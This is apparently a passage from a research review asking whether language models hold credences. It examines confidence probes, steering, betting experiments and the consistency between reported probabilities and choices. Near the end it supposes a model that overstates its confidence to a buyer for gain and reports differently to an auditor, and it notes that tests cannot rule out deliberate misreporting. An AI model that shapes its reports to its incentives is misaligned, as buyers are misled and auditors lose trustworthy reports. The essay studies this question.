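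Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B show that steering can change willingness to answer without changing knowledge. Pushing the hidden states in one direction made the model begin most of its wrong answers as refusals, though only about a third became full refusals. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, had the same effect. Pushing in the other direction turned refusals mostly into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. This doesn't show that Gemma 3 27B's steering vector works the same way, because Gemma is much larger and its task was different. A vector built from the first experiment, where declining was impossible, would be a fairer test. If it also made Gemma decline less often, willingness to choose the fifth option could not have entered the vector through the researchers' selection of examples.

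### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A single internal estimate might determine both a model's likely accuracy and the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found little sign of this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

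Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still read related information. If two numbers in the hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights, but their outputs always match. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, so the information about stated confidence was largely separate from the information about accuracy.

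The separation depends partly on the prompt. The two probes used hidden states from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a level of confidence. Miao and Ungar also compared the two directions using average states instead of probe weights. The cosine between the directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell to −0.63 when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply.

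They also steered the models along a direction for stated confidence, which moved Mistral's average stated confidence on math problems from 23% to 99%. They found the direction by comparing states from prompts with different notes attached, such as one telling the model to assume that it was probably wrong. The direction may therefore encode how confident the model has been told to sound. Such directions do seem to encode more than a habit of using particular words. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) extracted confidence directions using a scale from 0 to 9, a scale from 1 to 100 and the words "low", "medium" and "high". In the middle to late layers, all three directions were about equally good at changing the confidence that models stated on the 0-to-9 scale.

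Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe's prediction for each question to decide how far to steer the stated confidence. This reduced Mistral's calibration error on math problems from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. They conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for accurate reports but fail to use it when reporting. The result fits that view, but it also fits the view that the probe is like the doctor, who could make a patient's reports more accurate by telling the patient what to say. In these models, the direction that affects stated confidence carries little information about accuracy. The researchers supplied its connection to the accuracy direction, using an answer key to train the probe. They did not test whether changing the accuracy direction alone affects anything the model does.

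### From a correlate to a credence

A perfect predictor of accuracy would be a bad measure of credence. Suppose a model has a credence near 1 that people use only 10% of their brains. A perfect accuracy probe would give that answer a score near 0. Training a probe on right and wrong answers rewards it for correcting the model's mistakes, but a measure of credence should reproduce them. Cases where a model is confident and wrong are therefore the most informative about which of the two a probe measures.

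Changing the labels doesn't fully solve this. A probe trained on stated confidence may learn what the model will write, and one trained on declined questions may learn how cautious the model is. A probe would be more convincing if it were trained on one kind of behavior and could predict the others without retraining. For example, a probe trained on stated confidence should also predict which answers the model checks and which questions it declines, including when its confidence is misplaced.

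A credence also has to be about a particular proposition. Kumaran and colleagues added the same vector for every question, so they may have changed a general level of confidence that applies to every answer. To show that a state is the model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, researchers would have to strengthen that state and find that the model gives less credence to Sydney, while its opinions on unrelated subjects stay the same. Larger changes to the state should have larger effects, and evidence in the prompt should change the state just as it changed P(IK) in the rodeo example.

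Offering a model bets on both sides of a claim could separate its credence from its willingness to act. If steering makes the model more confident that Australia's capital is Canberra, the model should accept more bets on Canberra and fewer against it, but if steering only makes it more willing to bet, it should accept more of both.

A functionalist would have good reason to call a state that passed these tests a credence. If no single state passed, they could still look for a credence spread across many directions or layers, which a linear probe might miss. On the view that credences are whatever best explains the whole pattern of behavior, a model could have them even if researchers never found a state that encodes them.

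## Do models bet and choose as their probabilities imply?

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its probabilities without looking inside the network. They ask for a probability, then offer a choice that should depend on it. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if a claim is true and loses 1 point if it is false. For someone with a credence of $p$ in the claim, the expected gain is

$$pr - (1-p) = p(r+1) - 1,$$

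which is positive when $p$ is above $1/(r+1)$. With $r = 4$, this threshold is 20%. A model that gives the claim 30% should accept the bet, because it can expect to gain half a point, even though it thinks the claim is probably false.

Offering a model several bets on one claim can narrow down its credence. A model that accepts the bet at $r = 4$ but declines at $r = 2$, where the threshold is 33.3%, acts as if its credence were between 20% and 33.3%. Many ordinary decisions have the same structure. If failing to test a sick patient is four times as bad as testing a healthy one, a doctor should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above 20%.

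### Why the results are hard to interpret

These thresholds are correct only for a model that maximizes expected points. A model that declines the bet at 30% may be avoiding risk, and Ramsey and Savage needed extra assumptions to remove the same ambiguity. The stakes are also imaginary. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told their models that no real money was changing hands. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* ended its bets by asking whether the model would recommend accepting, so a "yes" may be advice to someone else.

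A choice can also match a probability merely because the model followed an instruction. If a prompt tells a model to test patients whose probability of disease is at least 20%, and the model writes "about 30%" while reasoning, it only has to compare two numbers. It could do this just as well with a number it had made up. Researchers can keep the model from reusing its stated number by asking for the probability and the choice in separate conversations. But the model may then reason differently in each, arrive at two different credences, and act on both.

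### Two conditions that don't depend on what the model wants

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* sets out two conditions that reported beliefs should meet if they are the credences behind an agent's choices. The conditions don't require assumptions about how a model weighs different mistakes. They apply to any agent that acts at least roughly on its credences, as long as the value of each action depends only on the fact in question, such as whether a patient is ill.

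First, if an agent's choices reveal information about that fact, its reported belief should include that information. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the reports are calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients. Twenty of those 40 (50%) have it, compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%), so the model's choices must have drawn on information that its reports left out.

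Second, choices should shift steadily with the reported probability. With only two options, the model should diagnose the disease more often as the probability rises. The experiment also let the model defer, which makes the condition looser. There must be some way to score the three actions, based on how much better each would be if the patient were ill, so that the average score rises with the reported probability.

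The researchers tested four models on 200 cases in each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. To measure violations of the first condition, they trained one statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the language model's choice. If the reported probability already contains all the information about the diagnosis that the choice reflects, adding the choice should not reduce the prediction error.

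| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the choice | Settings (out of 4) where choices clearly shifted with the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

A more sensitive test found some missing information in all 16 combinations of model and setting. The amount was small for the first three models in the table, and for two of them (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) the average reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The amount averaged 2% for fever and 16% for heart disease. Choices clearly met the second condition in nine combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on fever. The other six were inconclusive.

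If a model fails the first condition, that is stronger evidence that its reports are unreliable than that it has no credence. If a model with a credence of 0.3 reports 0.2 in one conversation and 0.4 in another, its choices will contain information about that credence that is missing from its noisy reports.

A model that always reported exactly half its credence would meet both conditions, because halving preserves the information and the order. Without assumptions about the model's preferences, the test can show that its reports rank patients correctly by credence, but not that a report of 30% means a credence of 0.3. The researchers also note that the test can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

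They separately used the law of total probability to check whether each model's probabilities were coherent. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this one. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its choices without being coherent.

### Inferring the costs from the choices

To find out whether 30% means 0.3, researchers need to know how bad the model considers each kind of mistake. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to infer this using the same four models and medical settings. They took the reported probabilities as the models' credences, then calculated which relative costs of a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral best explained the choices. They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the choice that the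 model made:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models were poor at describing their own priorities. The inferred costs owe part of their advantage to being fitted to the choices, but the researchers adjusted only two ratios to fit hundreds of decisions. Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The inferred costs usually moved towards the instructed ones, but they often moved too little or too far, and with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning they moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of cases. A model that declines a favorable bet may therefore have a low credence, or it may not have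 adopted the payoffs in the prompt.

The last column shows that models acted much more consistently when they could see a probability they had given earlier. But seeing it also changed the inferred costs, and the models deferred less often. Writing a probability into the prompt can therefore change how a model decides, as well as what information it has.

### One number behind thirteen decisions

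*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also specifies the payoffs, but estimates the threshold each model uses instead of assuming that the model follows instructions. The researchers fitted one hidden number to a model's 16 responses about each case, and that number predicted the responses of highly capable models well. Three of the requests asked for a probability or a rating, and 13 asked for a decision. One decision request stated no payoffs, and the other 12 expressed four thresholds in three ways each.

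For the 20% threshold, one prompt told the model to have a patient tested if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20%. A second stated that missing the disease was four times as bad as a needless test. The third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. An agent that maximized its expected score would make the same choice in all three.

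In the best models, a single stated probability predicted a response almost as well as all the other responses together, with over 90% of their predictive power above chance. For example, if predictions from the other responses put 90% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance is 50%, predictions from the stated probability alone would put at least 86% in the right order. In weak models, the stated probability had much less of that predictive power.

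Framing also affected weak models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little of this effect. The researchers don't call the effect irrational, since a model could reasonably be more averse to risk when betting.

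The predictions might succeed even if the model has no beliefs. Any system that has learned which words go with kidney disease will give an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure a high probability of the disease and recommend testing. The hidden number might then summarize the patient's record rather than the model's opinion of it.

A further experiment addresses this by varying the reasoning while keeping the case the same. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, without asking for a number. They then added a request for a probability to each piece of reasoning and sampled five answers. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

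They also sent all 16 requests after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. A model's probabilities and decisions predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. The patient's record was identical in both situations, so it can't explain the difference, but the text of the reasoning might. If the reasoning ends by calling the disease unlikely, a low probability and a decision not to test both follow naturally from those words.

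This is good evidence that a model can form a credence during a conversation and that the credence can then guide several responses. It also means we should expect some mismatch between a probability in one conversation and a choice in another, even from a model that always acts on its current credence.

### Bets against a model's own forecasts

Pal and colleagues found a much larger gap. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 Metaculus questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. In one conversation, they measured the model's probability for an event. In another, they gave it a market price and $100 to bet. If the model's probability $p$ is higher than the price $m$, it should bet on the event. A model that wants to maximize its expected money should bet all $100. One that wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its money should bet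 the fraction

$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

With a probability of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, that is $18.30.

No model bet on the side its probability favored in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the correct amount than a bet of zero would have been. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin toss, so the errors weren't simply due to misunderstanding the task. Models also mostly chose the same side under both goals, so their bets were not random.

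However, the models saw the market price only when they were about to bet. A price is evidence about the event, and a rational forecaster might move towards it. This alone shouldn't reverse the bet, since moving halfway from 0.554 to a price of 0.454 gives 0.504, which is still above the price. But the prompt also instructed the model to form its own estimate before betting, and that new estimate could fall on the other side of the price. For one of the two probability measures, the model had to answer "T" or "F" without reasoning, whereas it could reason before betting. The experiment shows that the probability measured without the price doesn't determine the bet. To find out whether a model bets against its credence, we would also need the estimate it formed just before betting.

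A second experiment doesn't require an exact threshold. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search less often as its confidence rises, however cautious it is. On a scale from −1 to 1, most models had positive but imperfect scores, though Mistral with stated confidence and Llama with assent probability scored about 0. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was much more likely to keep answers in which it had high confidence, scoring 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models that could decline to answer almost never did, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

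Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found much better agreement between models' decisions and their probability estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a contract was worth accepting if the probability of success was above 50%. They chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates of success. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts although its estimates fell only slightly, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. They fitted a separate attitude to risk for each model, which makes it easier for decisions to count as rational.

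### Confident captures in a game of hidden information

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On each turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for the royal piece's location in the same reply, so a change of conversation can't explain a mismatch between them. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made 62 captures of pieces it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only one of those pieces was.

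This is very poor calibration, but it isn't a gap between belief and action, because a player who thinks a piece is probably royal has an excellent reason to capture it. Joshi also found that in 73.6% of 91 captures, the model took a piece on a square it had not listed as a possible location for the royal piece. This doesn't contradict its stated beliefs either, because chess players capture pieces for many reasons. In one game, the model gave two squares 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the royal one. A clearer sign of a gap would be a model passing up the capture of a piece it considered 90% likely to be royal to make an unimportant move.

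In four other configurations, using models from Google and OpenAI, the share of confident captures that were right ranged from 2 of 14 to 4 of 8. These samples are too small to rank most of the models. Joshi also found no method, including one with access to the game's internal state, that reliably beat an even spread of probability once players could move the royal status, so the model was wrong to be confident at all.

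### Model strength, task or method?

Weaker models are part of the explanation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consistency rose with general capability across nine models, the newest of which were more recent than any Pal and colleagues tested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than the smaller GPT-4o mini when users challenged their answers. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration, though these figures are imprecise because they come from seven models.

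Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by varying one factor at a time. They gave models problems with a known correct probability and stated penalties, then divided the loss from a bad decision into two parts. If the penalty is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed case, the threshold is again 20%. When the correct probability is 30%, the expected penalty is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ for raising the alarm and $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ for staying silent.

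| Model's report | Model's choice | Loss from the wrong probability | Loss from not acting on the report | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | Raise the alarm | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model chooses correctly even though its report was wrong.

On simple problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost nothing at any threshold, but without reasoning its choices often failed to match its reports. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability and asked only for the choice. It reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without it, so some of the mismatch arose because the model failed to work out which action the probability favored.

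The main source of loss also depended on the task. For the same small model, Qwen3-8B, wrong probabilities caused most of the loss in weather forecasting, while failure to act on the probabilities caused more of it in a clinical task. When the model made its choice in the same conversation where it reported its probabilities, the total loss fell in all three tasks that Sun and colleagues tried.

The studies also measure success differently. Suppose a model states probabilities that are evenly spread between 0% and 50%, and accepts the bet with $r = 4$ only when its probability is above 40%. It wrongly declines the bet whenever its probability is between 20% and 40%, which is 40% of the time. A test with fixed thresholds, like Pal and colleagues' betting test, would find a serious gap between the model's probabilities and its bets. The method of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* would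 estimate a threshold of 40% and predict every choice correctly. Both results would be accurate, because the model's choices depend consistently on its probability but don't follow the odds.

Differences in method therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. Capability matters too, since the strongest models' estimated thresholds are closer to the instructed ones. No study has yet given the newest models Pal and colleagues' bets and shown them the market price before they state a probability. If they still bet against their own estimates in that test, the good results on medical cases and Werewolf may not extend to open-ended forecasting.

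### What success would establish

If credences are whatever best explains an agent's behavior, there is a strong case that a model that passes these tests has them. The theory also allows an agent to have credences to a greater or lesser degree. Credences explain the small models' behavior only loosely, so there may be no definite fact about which credences those models have.

The betting theory requires more precision than the four bets in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provide. Their thresholds are between 5% and 33.3%, so a model with a credence of 0.4 and one with a credence of 0.9 should both accept all four. The researchers also offered no bets against the event, so they couldn't rule out a general willingness to bet. Savage's theory further requires that a model's preferences satisfy his axioms, which none of these studies tested.

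For functionalists, the main question is whether the same internal state produces both the stated probability and the choice. In another experiment relevant to this question, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to choose well, with no feedback on its stated probabilities. Its choices improved in all three tasks, but its stated probabilities improved only slightly. In a further test, the improvement in choices carried over to cost ratios not used in training.

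Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut that bypasses forming a belief. A betting theorist could reply that the model's credences improved but its reports did not improve to match. To choose correctly at nine thresholds from 10% to 90%, a model must in effect place each probability in the right tenth of the scale, which is what having a credence requires on the betting theory. A functionalist would hesitate to call this state a credence, because we also expect a person's credences to affect their answer when asked how likely something is.

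## Which signal counts when a model's confidence signals disagree?

Tran measured four confidence signals in the same conversations and found that they moved in different directions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions. It answered a second time after the user either asked for the answer again, agreed with it, rejected it and offered a wrong one, or rejected it and offered the right one.

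The signals were stated confidence, string probability corrected for length, P(True) and a probe that Tran had trained to predict whether first answers were right and then left unchanged. The table shows the average change from the first answer to the second:

| User's message | Stated confidence | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
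| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

When the user only asked again, the model corrected none of its mistakes. On the 81 answers that stayed wrong, the probe's output still rose by 0.38 on average, so Tran concludes that the output follows whichever answer the model keeps, true or not. But when the user next allowed the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it did so for 94% of these wrong answers and 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

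The probe result doesn't hold for most other models. Tran first tested the probes on the questions used to train them. On new questions, the rise after a repeated request was 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but close to zero for one of the other four models and negative for three. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a consistent fall in stated confidence. These results are exploratory, because both of Tran's preregistered hypotheses failed to meet their preset standards. The disagreement between the signals does hold across models.

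When confidence signals respond to different messages, this shows that something besides a shared credence affects at least some of them, but it doesn't rule out a shared credence. Tran therefore goes too far in arguing that such signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Two thermometers can disagree because the sun is shining on one of them, although both respond to the temperature of the air. Similarly, string probability may rise because the model is repeating words from earlier in the conversation.

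### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Researchers disagree about which signal is more accurate. Kim and Kang report that a 2023 study found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while a 2024 study found token probabilities better on less common questions. They also report a study that found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence.

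Kim and Kang show that how researchers compare the signals can change which one does better. They tested five models on each of four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. For each question, they kept the model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when calculating the answer's token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

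The change also made token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, where guessing scores 0.5, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better signal clearly switched. Most of the effect came from the instruction. Asking for a short answer was enough by itself to remove the average advantage of stated confidence, perhaps because a model given only a question is more likely to reply in a full sentence.

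Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form, models expressed 0.114 more confidence in it than in another accepted form of the same answer. The models expressed only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one.

### How models produce a stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate its answer beforehand and retrieve the stored evaluation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer and then a request to rate its confidence. A hidden state can depend only on the text up to its own position, so the state at the line break right after the answer can't reflect the request.

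Changing the hidden state at that line break raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated, but the same change one token later had no effect. Replacing the state with one from a question on which the model had low confidence lowered its stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changing the state at the last token of the answer also affected stated confidence, while changing it at the first token did not, so the evaluation seems to form as the model finishes its answer.

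The researchers then blocked connections inside the network. When they stopped the position that produces the rating from using the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant position. Blocking the line break changed up to 21%. This is good evidence that a stored evaluation contributes to stated confidence. But most ratings still didn't change, so the information must also take other routes, and the researchers describe retrieval as the main mechanism, not the only one. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the stored evaluation isn't simply a copy of them.

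The evaluation may concern whether to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later prompt, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 on the same scale. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

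A real credence could produce the same gap. People act on their false beliefs as well as their true ones, so their confidence should predict their choices better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran tried to separate the two explanations by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This remainder could be a willingness to commit to answers or the mistaken part of a credence.

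Hidden states from Gemma 4 31B give some support to the first explanation. A probe on the state right after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, and its outputs formed two separate clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% of answers the model withheld. We expect a degree of belief to vary more gradually, but a probe trained to separate two decisions tends to produce two clusters.

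Developers can also train stated confidence to follow another signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state as its confidence the share of ten sampled answers that were right. The planned version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. With those questions included, the score for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model then stated almost only "5%" or "95%". After such training, agreement between the two signals is not independent evidence that both reflect the same credence, because the training produced that agreement.

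### Six rules and one case

Suppose a model answers that a minor painter died in 1742, and states a confidence of 95%. Of 100 sampled answers, 60 give 1742 and the rest give other years. A probe trained on right and wrong answers outputs 40%. The model also declines a bet that wins 1 point if the painter died in 1742 and loses 1 point otherwise. Here is what six rules for choosing among these signals would give as its credence in 1742:

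| Rule | Credence in 1742 | Theory of credence that supports the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take the signal that best predicts accuracy | 40% or 60%, depending on the signals' records | None directly |
| Take what drives action | Below 50%, if the model maximizes expected points | Betting dispositions; representation by preferences |
| Take the sincere report | 95%, if the report is sincere | Thought about evidential probability, if the thought also guides choices |
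| Take the internal state behind the signals | Unknown until researchers find the state | Functional role |
| Take the hidden number that best explains all the signals | About 50% to 73%, depending on the weights | Interpretation of the whole agent |
| Take none, because the signals measure different things | No single number | None directly, though a primitive notion allows it |

Accuracy is the easiest standard to test, and the right one for someone deciding which answers to check. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues studied, it would favor sampling agreement. But, as with probes, a signal that perfectly predicted which answers were correct would not show how convinced the model was of its mistakes. Given Kim and Kang's results, treating the more accurate signal as the credence would also mean that changing the text before an answer could switch the credence from the model's stated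 confidence to its token probability, even if the answer and the stated confidence stayed the same.

Choices show what a model relies on when something is at stake, and interpreting them doesn't require an answer key. They do require an assumption about how much the model dislikes losing. If a loss matters $\lambda$ times as much to it as an equal gain, it should accept the bet only when its credence $p$ satisfies

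$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A model with a credence of 0.6 would decline the bet if it weighted losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains, which is quite possible. With a credence of 0.95, it would have to weight losses more than 19 times as heavily. The refusal is therefore strong evidence against a credence of 0.95 but weak evidence against 0.6. Also offering a bet against 1742 would help, because a model that simply avoids losses may decline both bets.

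A report is explicitly about the painter, whereas researchers have to work out what a probe or a refusal is about. If the model formed its evaluation before anyone asked for a number, we also have less reason to think it made the number up on request. But a report of confidence is sincere only if it matches how confident the speaker thinks they are, and we can't check this without another way to find out what the model believes. Kumaran also warns that a self-report may track something other than what it appears to be about.

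The best case for a single internal state comes from simple tasks with images. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They then measured the difference between the logits of the two answers. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger difference were more likely to be right. As the images got easier, the difference grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones.

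We would expect this if the logits reflect a noisy internal measure of the contrast. On an easy image, it takes a lot of noise to cause a mistake, and even then the measure will usually end up only just past the dividing line. The models also tended to withhold answers when the difference was small, so one graded state could explain the answers, the token probabilities and the choices about whether to answer. But the full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, and recalling a painter's dates may also involve several states. In Gemma 4 31B, the direction that predicted correctness was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted withholding an answer, and Miao and Ungar found a similar separation between accuracy and stated confidence. If several states are involved, a functionalist would have to decide which, if any, has the role of a credence.

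If we estimate a single hidden number behind all the signals, we can correct for their known faults. On the log-odds scale, 95%, 60% and 40% are 2.94, 0.41 and −0.41. If we trust the three equally, their average is 0.98, or 73%. But if this model states 95% for almost every answer, we learn nothing about the painter from its report. Leaving that report out gives an average of 0, or 50%. The model might decline the bet at either probability, but at 73% it would have to weigh losses about 2.7 times as heavily as gains.

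We can average any set of numbers, so an average isn't evidence of a credence. The hidden number also has to predict new responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, one hidden number predicted stated probabilities and decisions, but the researchers did not try to use it to explain probes or token probabilities. A good reason to leave the probe out is that its 40% partly reflects the researchers' answer key.

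The remaining rule is to treat the signals as measures of different things, which therefore don't conflict. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a clear example, in which a model states its confidence both before and after it reasons about a question. The first number estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly, and the second the chance that the answer it gave is right, so it could reasonably state 60% before and 95% after. In the painter case, sampling agreement reflects what the model would write on other runs, so it need not match the model's confidence in this answer. But the model's stated confidence of 95% and its refusal to bet both concern whether the painter died in 1742. If both came in the same conversation, with no new evidence in between, we still have to explain the difference.

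On balance, 95% is the least plausible credence. Nothing else the model did supports it, and small models often state very high confidence whether or not they are right. The choice between 40% and 60% depends on how strongly the model avoids losses and whether it uses the information that the probe reads.

### Fragmentation

A model might have one credence that guides its reports and another that guides its bets. Philosophers call a mind fragmented if different sets of beliefs guide it in different situations. In 1982, David Lewis gave his own beliefs about Princeton as an example. He once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but different ones guided him in different situations.

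Andreas's artificial encyclopedia shows how a network's output could follow a similar pattern. The network generated articles that contradicted one another, but a single article could be coherent because the network imitated one author at a time. In the painter case, the fragments would belong to different tasks, and the same assistant could switch between them within one conversation.

One result from the previous section fits the idea that separate credences guide a language model's reports and decisions. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B only to make good choices, its choices improved much more than its stated probabilities. But in the experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a statistical model with two hidden numbers predicted the responses no better than a model with one, which is evidence against separate credences. Language models may still have separate credences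 in other tasks, or the two credences may have been too similar in these cases for the second number to help.

We could explain away any inconsistency by adding another fragment, so a fragment's number should count as a credence only if it responds to evidence and predicts new behavior of the same kind. In the painter example, researchers could ask the model for its confidence in every plausible year and offer it bets on each one. If the stated confidences and the credences implied by the bets each add up to about 1, but consistently favor different years, it is reasonable to attribute two sets of credences to the model. If every new prompt requires a new set, the credences explain nothing, and we might as well say that the model has none.

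### Does disagreement make a model dishonest?

Whether the model's report about the painter counts as honest depends on which signal researchers compare it with. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want a model's words to match its own uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures this by comparing how decisively a model asserts a claim with the share of its sampled replies that don't contradict the claim. For the painter, the gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the model overstates its confidence. If the model had answered 1742 in 95 of the 100 samples and been wrong, Yona and colleagues would call its answer an honest mistake.

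*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses a different standard, under which a model's confidence should equal the share of its possible answers that are right. In the painter case, this share is 60% if he died in 1742 and at most 40% if he didn't. To be honest by this standard, the model would need to know whether he died that year. The standard is a reasonable training goal but a poor definition of honesty, because a sincere person can be wrong about how likely they are to be right.

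We normally call people dishonest only if they assert something they don't believe, usually to mislead. Someone who claims to be 95% sure and then refuses an even bet may be lying, but may also be a poor judge of their own confidence or afraid of losing. The same explanations could apply when a model's signals disagree. If the model is fragmented, with one credence guiding its reports and another guiding its bets, its report could match the first but misrepresent the second.

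A change in the model's reported confidence would be better evidence of dishonesty if it followed what the model stood to gain while the model's choices stayed the same. Suppose a model earns points for selling a painting and tells a buyer that it is 95% sure who painted it. It tells an auditor, whose decision earns it nothing, that it is 50% sure. If it has the same evidence and declines the same bets in both conversations, the incentive probably changed what it said and not what it believed.
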